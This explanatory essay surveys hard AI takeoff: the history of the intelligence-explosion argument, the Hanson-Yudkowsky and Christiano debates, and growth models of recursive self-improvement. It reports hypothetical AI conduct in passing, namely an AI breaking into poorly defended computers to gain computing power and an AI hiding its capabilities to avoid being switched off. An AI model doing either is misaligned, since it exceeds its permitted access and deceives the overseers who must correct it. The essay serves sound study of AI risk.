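# Hard AI takeoff in days or weeks, and whether a surprise takeoff can be forecast

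## What a hard takeoff is and what it would mean to be surprised by one

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within days or weeks. Writers on the subject usually suppose that AI systems would cause it by doing AI research themselves, since each improvement would make them better at finding the next. No hard takeoff has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one could happen and whether anyone would foresee it.

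A hard takeoff might start at an AI company that already lets its models write much of its code and run many of its experiments. At some point the models can also judge which experiments are worth running, and the company no longer needs its human researchers for any step that holds up the work. The models then build a successor that is better at AI research than they were, so it builds its own successor sooner. If the first of these generations takes sixteen days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, five generations fit into 31 days, which is shorter than a parliament's summer recess. A month-long takeoff would be an extreme case of the general worry in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that decisions will come due on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for".

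The halving comes from a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. As the philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI labour keeps doubling computing speeds, and faster computers make the AI researchers faster. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third half a year, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. Nobody expects infinitely many doublings to happen, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink all the way towards zero.

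### The origin of the argument

In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that, once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested how this could happen. He imagined that people could build a machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, and then put it to work designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point.

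Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

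Good doubted that machines would stay at human-level ability for long. In 1962, a speaker on British television had argued that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

The 1965 argument doesn't say how fast a takeoff would be, and it would hold just as well if each generation of machines took ten years. Good's reason for expecting speed is in the 1959 lecture and rests on a separate guess that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near some "critical size", so "only a very short transition period" would lie between having no very good machine and having a great many. Good wanted that period to be longer, to give people a chance to adapt, and favoured simulating intelligence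 on ordinary computers for that reason. Useful machines well short of human level now exist in large numbers, so the guess looks wrong about AI in general. Something like it might still hold for AI research, if the last few tasks that need a human are what prevents AI systems from developing their successors on their own.

### The loop and how to measure it

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and even loops whose gains soon fizzle out. A company can therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement in this sense when nothing dramatic is happening. An intelligence explosion requires a loop powerful enough to keep progress accelerating, but it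 can take any length of time. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion that is over in weeks.

Most routes to an intelligence explosion are too slow for a takeoff in days or weeks. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops by what the AI systems improve. If they improve chip production, each round has to wait years for new factories. If they improve chip technology, factories have to adopt it and then make new chips, which takes many months. Software improvements are faster, since the main delay is training a new top model, which takes about three months, and adjusting an existing model takes much less. So a hard takeoff would almost certainly have to be a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. Even then, a single full training run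 would take longer than the whole takeoff. Davidson and colleagues give such delays as a reason to doubt that an explosion would be extremely sudden.

The loop closes when AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI systems can replace all the human researchers at an AI company. This takes much more than automating programming. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers programming automated when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a company might still need people to decide what to try next. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* has a further milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR), which comes close to full automation. A SAR does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough that a company can run many copies.

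When the number of chips is fixed, counting them doesn't measure progress, so researchers often use effective compute instead, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. For example, if a company uses 100 units of computation to train a model, and its researchers then find a method that produces an equally good model with 50, software efficiency has doubled. The company's 100 units can now do what would have taken 200 before, so its effective compute has risen from 100 to 200 with the same chips.

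The measure also shows how much software would have to improve in a hard takeoff. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a step in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently required about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. With a fixed stock of chips, software efficiency would have to double ten times to achieve that. To do it in three weeks, researchers, whether human or AI, would have to double efficiency about every two days.

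### What counts as fast

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was using the phrase "hard takeoff" by September 1998. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) sorted possible futures by whether the singularity, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, would come through a hard takeoff, through a soft takeoff, or not at all. He ranked one kind of "very hard takeoff" as the most likely, though he admitted that it was foolish to bet. His second most likely future was one in which people never learn to manage complex software and no singularity comes.

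In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would happen in "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors".

Most later discussion starts from the three classes of takeoff in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measures a takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one, because he expected effort to rise after human level and thought further progress would probably get no harder. The classes don't cover a takeoff of three weeks, which is too long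 for "fast" and too short for "moderate", yet a government would find it hardly easier to deal with than one of three days.

Since then, the meanings of "fast" and "hard" have shifted. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, still illustrates a fast takeoff with "days or even hours". The definition on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, allows a hard takeoff to take "minutes, days, or months". The AI 2027 forecast describes an intelligence explosion "on the scale of months-years", which many people would also call fast.

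Some of the disagreement is only about when a takeoff starts. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, sorts takeoffs into those that take under one year, under three and under ten. But Davidson normally measures from when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do 100%, which is about where a hard takeoff begins. Davidson's best guess for the next period, from general human-level AI to superintelligence, is less than a year, which could mean a few weeks or eleven months. Someone can therefore expect both a three-year takeoff by Davidson's measure and a hard takeoff at the end of it.

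### Speed, abruptness and visibility

Vinge's definition of a hard takeoff combines two claims, that the transition takes hours and that it comes without obvious warning signs. Bostrom also combined them in *Superintelligence*, writing that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". It is better to treat speed, lack of warning, and whether progress comes in a jump as three separate questions.

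A takeoff's speed is how much calendar time it takes, while its abruptness depends on whether capability jumps from one level to another or passes through every level in between. Continuous progress can still be very steep. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are close in height but skiing down would still be dangerous.

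Ord's work suggests that how abrupt a takeoff looks depends partly on how often somebody checks. In a research loop, capability rises one step with each generation. The volume rises in a similar way when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are thirty metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is too short for most listeners to notice. If AI generations took months, anyone who saw only the finished models would see jumps. If each generation took an afternoon, the same person checking once a week would see a very steep climb but no individual steps.

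Visibility is whether people can tell that a takeoff is happening. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, warns of "major strategic surprise". In the case it describes, AI research speeds up enormously in secret inside companies, and outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems start operating in the world, when the impact is suddenly very large. This could happen over two years, rather than weeks, and still shock outsiders.

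A takeoff can be fast, abrupt or hidden without being the other two. A company could go smoothly from human-level to vastly superhuman systems in three weeks while publishing its test results daily, which would be fast but neither abrupt nor hidden. Progress would be abrupt but slow overall if a new training method made a public model far more capable than its predecessor overnight and the next gain of that size took five years. It would be hidden but gradual if a company improved its systems steadily for a decade and showed them to nobody. Outsiders would have very different amounts of time to act in these cases, and in the hidden case they would not know they had time to act.

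### Surprise about what, and to whom

An event surprises a group of people if they thought it unlikely shortly before it happened. Anyone who says a takeoff would be a surprise therefore has to specify who would be surprised and which feature of the takeoff they would have thought unlikely.

A forecast can be about whether a hard takeoff will happen, when it will happen, or what form it will take. Good made all three kinds of prediction about ultraintelligent machines. Good called it unquestionable that an intelligence explosion would follow the first such machine, which nobody has yet been able to check. In the 1959 lecture, Good assumed that a really useful artificial brain would arrive within a century and guessed that it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which points to the 1970s or 1980s. In the 1965 paper, Good considered it more probable than not that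 an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. Good's expectation that the machine would be a very large artificial neural network that learns through positive and negative reinforcement has held up better than the suggestion that its neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters. Good declined to guess the principles of the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* describes a similar difficulty among science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to write specific stories about future technology.

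The audiences differ just as much. Staff at the leading AI companies often work with new models before the public can, and they are familiar with the idea of automating AI research. OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Toner and colleagues write that the idea is almost unheard of in many other circles. Outside forecasters have benchmark scores and whatever the companies choose to release about their own use of AI. Governments have had little more, because the first transparency laws do not focus on signs of automated research. A takeoff that a company's engineers had expected for months could therefore surprise government ministers and most of the public.

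The engineers might be surprised too. As AI systems take over more of the research, Toner and colleagues expect their work to become harder for humans to follow and the time to review it to shrink. Experts at the workshop also disagreed about what would happen. Some expected rapid acceleration and others an early plateau, and each group could explain away the evidence that seemed to favour the other's view.

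Some people also argue that nobody could forecast a surprise takeoff, even in principle, because people who foresee an event are not surprised when it comes.

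## Arguments for and against a takeoff in days or weeks

Until recently, the case that a hard takeoff could happen rested almost entirely on reasoning. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made that case at length in late 2008, in an argument with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

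Yudkowsky expected a fast, local increase in capability, which he called "FOOM". Fast meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and local meant that it would happen inside a single project and leave everyone else far behind. But ten days later he wrote that a takeoff of two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

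### An improver that improves itself

Yudkowsky thought that through nearly all of history, people used the brains evolution gave them to develop science and tools, but almost nothing they built changed the brain itself. A scientist who finds a better way to run experiments becomes a better scientist, for example, but her brain stays the same. An AI could escape this restriction. If it finds a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses, it can install the new one and start on the next problem with a better memory.

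He compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who receives $10 a year and spends it has received $30 after three years, so the total rises in a straight line. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth:

dy/dt = m·y, which gives y = e^(m·t)

Here y is the size of the investment (starting at 1), t is time and m is the interest rate. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI with an equation like this. The equation also gives no reason to expect a takeoff in weeks, because the curve has the same shape whether m is 5% a year or 5% an hour.

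Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff because he thought a self-improving system should either stall or race ahead. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster once, perhaps by 50%, and then stops improving. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. For a system to keep improving at a pace people would find comfortable, each improvement would have to make the next one harder by almost exactly the right amount. Yudkowsky called this narrow range the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought AI was unlikely to fall within it.

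The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, was his model for a sudden start. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms, and k is the average number of new splits that each split causes. When Enrico Fermi's team pulled the last control rod out far enough, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron intensity began to double every two minutes, which would not have happened at a k of 0.9994. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, long enough for the intensity to double fourteen times and grow about 16,000-fold.

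A threshold of this kind could explain why a takeoff starts suddenly. Its speed after that depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Ord notes that a round can take seconds when an AI agent redesigns the software around its model, months when the aim is a better way to train new models from scratch, or decades when the aim is a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. The short rounds change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the rest improves too. If generation times can't fall below some minimum, growth might speed up for a while and then settle at a steady, faster rate, though a rate set by machines could still be much too fast for people.

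Hanson doubted that the loop would be strong enough. He wrote that dozens of factors in a real economy speed each other up, and that the result is usually ordinary exponential growth with a rare jump to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that help each other and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can build a model in which growth becomes infinite. The disagreement is about the size of the returns to research, which growth models try to estimate, so reasoning alone can't settle it.

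### A few big insights or thousands of small ones

Yudkowsky also expected improvements to come in bursts. Some discoveries set off a cascade, in which each development makes the next possible. Farming, for example, produced surpluses, which supported cities, specialists and writing. Other discoveries are insights that make a class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. If intelligence depends mostly on a few insights, an AI that learned to do AI theory might find several of them in a row.

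Hanson expected minds to improve gradually, as cities do. A city works because people have got an enormous number of interdependent details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let its inventors build one so good that it takes over the world.

Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and these usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

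Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's engineers had only a weak self-improvement loop, because better tools had not given them better brains. He may well be right about Engelbart, but an AI that can rewrite any part of itself still has to know which changes would help. Hanson made this point before the main debate began, writing that the ability to make such changes need not bring "the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

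### Spare computing power

A project might also find a large supply of resources it had not yet used, which Yudkowsky called a resource overhang. In one of his examples, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents many more, and the same software has thousands of times more computing power. An AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas brains in the human line took about five million years to grow fivefold.

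He suspected that ordinary chips were an overhang. A processor in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. If the only obstacle was that programmers had not worked out how to make fast chips think, the first good solution might think at computer speed from the start. Bostrom later added written knowledge as another overhang, since an AI that had just learned to read well could read the whole internet and know far more afterward.

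*Superintelligence 6*, from a reading group on Bostrom's book, asks why an overhang of hardware or text would still be unused when AI reached human level. An AI would probably read most of the internet while learning to read well. A team that could benefit from more hardware would buy it long before its system reached human level. An overhang can therefore cause a sudden jump only if something kept people from using it earlier, and that obstacle needs explaining too.

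### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky thought that a dull person and a genius were close together on the scale of possible minds, so an AI that was improving quickly would pass through the human range almost without pausing. People notice the difference because they spend their lives among humans. His main evidence was that only humans build reactors, even though a few million years of evolution separate them from chimpanzees and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He concluded that better brain designs had not become harder to find on the way to human level.

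He saw no reason for progress to stop there either. Scientists chase red herrings and cling to silly ideas, and he guessed that correcting such flaws would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without any idea how to make a car.

A stronger objection came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took up Hanson's side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) quotes and explains the exchange that followed. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products that forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap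 overnight when it finally does. AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements as they go.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear plants, yet brains shaped by chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to do it. But he accepted that the curve should look somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. Alexander came to think that the comparison with chimpanzees shouldn't count for much. That seems right, because evolution's blind search let the easy gains accumulate.

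### One project against the world

Hanson's main objection in 2008 was to the "local" half of the prediction. He estimated that a project would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. To do this in a week, it would have to double about every three hours. Yudkowsky said he had a less extreme scenario in mind, in which programmers might spend some years getting the AI to a critical point. From there, it would need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to develop advanced nanotechnology, after which it could grow much further.

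Hanson also expected fast change. He counted three earlier jumps, the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry, and said the economy grew a hundred or more times faster after each. From these he extrapolated that the economy would double about once a month after the next jump, and Yudkowsky attacked this extrapolation. But Hanson expected much of the world to share in the growth. In the 2011 debate, he said that Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, because it needed trading partners and other places could copy it. Farming had spread about half by farmers taking land and half by their neighbours copying them. Only the first humans had displaced nearly all their rivals, who could neither trade with them nor learn from them.

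So a lot depended on whether AI projects would copy each other. Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't. The projects he knew in 2011 wrote most of their own code, so he compared them to species, which share genes only among their own members.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the problem into one line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort people and machines put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The rate of progress equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. If the effort doubles while the difficulty halves, progress becomes four times as fast. This equation is true by definition, so the argument is about how the two quantities change once AI reaches human level.

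Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise because human-level AI would attract money and researchers. It would rise faster after a point he called the crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself, so that each gain in ability adds to the effort going into further improvement. He was less sure about recalcitrance. It might fall sharply if only one last insight were missing, or if a project could make its system much smarter just by buying hardware or giving it more to read. But he thought it was hard to judge how difficult AI algorithms would be to improve.

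Feedback can exist long before the crossover without speeding up progress much. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom's argument needs AI to supply most of the effort, and he doesn't estimate how much effort that would take or when it would happen.

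More attention may also help less than he assumed. Government funding for renewable energy in rich countries rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but the reading group's organiser found surprisingly little sign of this in measures of how the technologies improved. This isn't strong evidence about AI, which is a different field, but it suggests that a rapid increase in funding can leave the pace of progress largely unchanged.

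Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), described the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much smarter a system gets by applying its thinking to improving itself. He asked readers to imagine minds that run a million times as fast as ours and so live through a year in 31 seconds. If developing the next generation of computer chips, which takes us eighteen months, required only thinking, these minds would need about 47 seconds. But it also requires factories and experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 47 seconds and eighteen months.

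### Whether a slightly worse system comes first

Christiano argued in 2018 that powerful technologies have weaker predecessors, and that a slightly weaker version of something world-changing should already change the world quite a lot. He drew a testable prediction from this. He expected world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Everyone would notice a four-year doubling, because growth would have to rise from about 3% a year to an average of 19%.

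Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI research. Before any AI is great at improving itself, an earlier one will be mediocre at it, and one before that will help a little. By the time the great one arrives, progress will already be fast. He expected runaway growth eventually, and Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. His argument therefore counts more against a takeoff without warning than against a very fast one. For example, world output could double in four years, then in one, and AI could still go from human level to far beyond it in the last few weeks.

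Yudkowsky disputed the inference that takeoff would be gradual if the first self-improving AI were mediocre. He wrote that feedback loops don't behave smoothly, and that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He added that humans had taken about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI, which is a very short time by evolutionary standards. By analogy, the mediocre AI might come a month or even an hour before the great one.

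Alexander wasn't convinced by the comparison with a reactor. He argued that any AI that can keep improving itself is in some sense above the threshold, but might still take years over each step. He also doubted that an AI must be able to do either all of AI research or none of it. In many laboratories, interns do much of the work and need the professor only for the hardest problems, so an AI could presumably do two thirds of the research before it could do all of it.

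Yudkowsky had better answers on whether anyone would see a takeoff coming. Regulators might keep useful AI off the market for years, so that it never showed up in economic growth. An AI that expected people to switch it off might hide how capable it was. Progress that looks smooth on a graph can also have sudden effects. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything within a year. Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky thought money, jobs and benchmarks were the wrong measures, he should name another, and Christiano would predict gradual progress in that too.

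Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both expected steady progress until shortly before the end. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems have since reached that standard, but this is little evidence of whether a takeoff would last weeks or years.

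### How AI was in fact built

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pictured a small team working in a basement, using some deep new insights to build an AI that could reprogram itself. The leading systems came instead from large companies, which trained language models on much of the text on the internet using as many chips as they could afford. This weakens the overhang argument. Models used the text before they could read at a human level, because they learned to read from it, and the companies had been buying hardware for years before their models could do research.

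AI also took longer to cross the range of human ability than Yudkowsky's picture suggested. Language models took several years to go from writing passable school essays to producing new mathematics, and even then they were still weak at some ordinary jobs. Several years is short compared with AI's seventy-year history, so he may have been right that the range is narrow, but people had plenty of time to watch the progress. Humans did most of the research during those years, so we can't tell from them how fast AI researchers would progress from there. The record contains no evidence that progress must stop at human level.

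Hanson wrongly expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, but he was right that AI projects would copy each other. The main companies all build on the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017, and their best models are often only months apart. But a lead of a few months would matter more if progress sped up. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which could lead to the local takeoff that Hanson thought unlikely.

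The gradual automation of AI research is the best test of the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In 2022 Alexander suggested that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, already counted as an AI that helps a little with AI research. More than four years later, AI does far more of the work and there has been no hard takeoff, so the period Yudkowsky put at a month has lasted years. He could reply that all these systems are still below the threshold, like Fermi's reactor before the last twelve inches of control rod were withdrawn, and nothing so far rules this out. But the idea that AI would be useless for research until shortly before it could do all of the research now looks wrong.

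It is too early to tell whether Christiano's economic prediction is right. AI has attracted investment on the scale that he and Yudkowsky discussed, but world output is far from doubling in four years. If companies automate AI research before AI transforms the rest of the economy, the final stage could begin without the boom that Christiano expected as a warning. Most of the earlier signs would then be inside the companies.

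### Who still expects days or weeks

Most current forecasts of a sharp takeoff, such as AI 2027, describe one that takes months rather than weeks. The clearest recent defence of a faster takeoff is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025, with a note added in July 2026). Byrnes says that most AI safety researchers consider the old fast-takeoff scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified", but that he still believes most of it.

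Byrnes also expects a fast takeoff, but for different reasons than Yudkowsky. He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will eventually discover a very different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Once the new kind of AI can do anything impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take at most about thirty person-years of further research, compared with millions in AI 2027. He thinks this could take between zero and two calendar years. At the low end, the training run that produces the first system clearly relevant to human-level AI would continue until the system is superintelligent, perhaps within the same week.

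This takeoff doesn't need recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the system more intelligent) would stay low as the AI improved, so the takeoff could be fast without more effort going into improving it. There would also be a hardware overhang again. Byrnes guesses that the new AI could run on something like one gaming graphics card, in which case the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies.

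Byrnes argues against Christiano that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he can't see what it would be. This is a weak point in his argument, because nobody has the algorithm yet and its bottlenecks may only become clear when people try to make it work. He also expects language models to remain ordinary research aids, like a programming library or a search engine. Nearly everything else in his argument depends on this premise, but he chooses not to argue for it in the essay. He adds that even if language models discovered the new algorithm by themselves, his main concern would still be what happens after that.

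## Growth models and the conditions for a takeoff in weeks

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how strong the loop of recursive self-improvement would be, and neither had good numbers for estimating it. Researchers have since modeled the loop, mostly by adapting economists' models of technological progress. These models can show what would have to be true for a hard takeoff to happen within a few weeks, but not that one will happen. They assume that AI systems improve AI through ordinary research, so they don't cover the sudden new algorithm that Byrnes expects.

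### The basic model

The simplest version has two quantities. S is software efficiency, and E is all the research effort that anyone has ever put into improving it, added up. If both start at 1, the model assumes that

S = E^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of E. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple the total effort to double efficiency. A low r means ideas quickly get harder to find. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already used some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

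While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, AI systems do it. On a fixed stock of chips, a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort now arrives at a rate proportional to S:

dE/dt = c·S = c·E^r

Here c is a constant that sets the starting speed. Whether progress accelerates depends on which grows faster, the work or the workforce.

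Suppose r is 2. To raise S from 1 to 2, the AI researchers must raise E from 1 to 1.41, which is 0.41 units of work. To raise S from 2 to 4, they must raise E from 1.41 to 2, which is 0.59 units, or 1.41 times as much work as before. But there are now twice as many of them, so this doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the previous one. The next takes 0.71 times as long again. For any value of r, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before and has twice the workforce, which gives

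next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^((1−r)/r)

When r is above 1, progress accelerates because each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is exactly 1, work and workforce grow equally, so the doubling time stays constant. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. An intelligence explosion in this model therefore requires r to be above 1 as well as machines that can design machines, whereas Good called the explosion unquestionable once such machines existed.

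### What four weeks would require

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's toy model. At r = 2, all the doublings, including the first, take about 3.4 times as long as the first alone. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and together they take about 9.2 times as long as the first. For the whole process to finish in four weeks at r = 2, the first doubling has to take about 8 days.

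AI research was much slower than that in late 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that software efficiency was growing about sixfold a year, or doubling every 141 days. Research would have to be moving about 17 times as fast when the fully automated loop starts.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | All doublings compared with the first | First doubling, if all take four weeks | Speed-up needed at the start |
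|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 | 3.1 days | 46-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.8 | 5.8 days | 24-fold |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 | 8.2 days | 17-fold |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 10.4 days | 14-fold |

Raising r shortens the takeoff by less and less. However large r is, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, because the workforce only doubles each time. The whole takeoff therefore always takes at least twice as long as the first doubling. For a four-week takeoff in this model, a company's research must already be at least ten times as fast as in 2025 when it removes the last human. Partly automated research could build up to that speed over several years.

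The 17-fold figure also depends on how fast software was already improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from threefold to tenfold a year, some for one stage of training and others for the whole process. At r = 2, the required speed-up would be 28-fold starting from the slowest rate and 13-fold starting from the fastest.

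In the four-week example at r = 2, the first ten doublings take 27 days and make software about a thousand times as efficient. All later doublings would have to happen in the remaining 21 hours, and the AI systems would reach a physical limit during those hours or earlier. The limit would restrict how far the takeoff goes but hardly change how long it lasts, because stopping after ten doublings would end it less than a day sooner. The duration would change much more if returns began to fall long before the systems reached the limit.

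A similar calculation with no initial speed-up gives a much slower explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half after AI R&D is fully automated, if returns stayed high and nothing else got in the way. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the arithmetic behind this estimate. The first doubling takes four and a half months, each later doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series takes 19 months.

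The last four weeks of those 19 months would contain infinitely many doublings. But when those weeks began, software would already be about 2,000 times as efficient as it was at full automation, and the AI systems would have passed human level long before. Any explosion of this shape has a very fast final month, but it is a hard takeoff only if the systems are still roughly at human level when that month starts.

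### Improvements that arrive in steps

The equations above assume that each small gain feeds back into research at once. Ord finds that infinite growth is much harder to reach if improvements arrive only once per generation, because generation times then have to shrink fast enough. Halving them each time, as in Solomonoff's model, is enough. But if the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total time grows without limit, so capability is still finite at every date. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay before improvements feed back also prevents growth from becoming infinite.

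A takeoff in weeks requires enough cycles of self-improvement, though not infinite growth. If each cycle takes at least a week, four weeks allow at most four, and each must make software 5.6 times as efficient to reach a thousandfold gain. If a cycle takes a day, four weeks allow 28, and each needs a gain of only 28%. A 28% gain is much easier to imagine than a 5.6-fold one, so a hard takeoff probably needs cycles of a few days or less, as well as high returns and a fast start.

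Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times as fast, the field would make a decade of progress every year, even without further acceleration.

### Whether returns are above 1

Researchers can test whether r is above 1 by comparing how often software efficiency has doubled with how often research effort has doubled. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects the evidence on efficiency. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch estimated a doubling time of about 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. Shorter and rougher studies found doubling times of 4 to 6 months for translation and only 25 days for the video game Dota. Among algorithms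 in general, not only those used in AI, nearly half of the types showed almost no improvement over several decades.

Eth and Davidson settled on about six months for language models. They thought eight months was too slow, because it leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, and a competing estimate of about four months was too fast, because it includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They concluded that software had probably been improving faster than the research workforce was growing, which puts r above 1.

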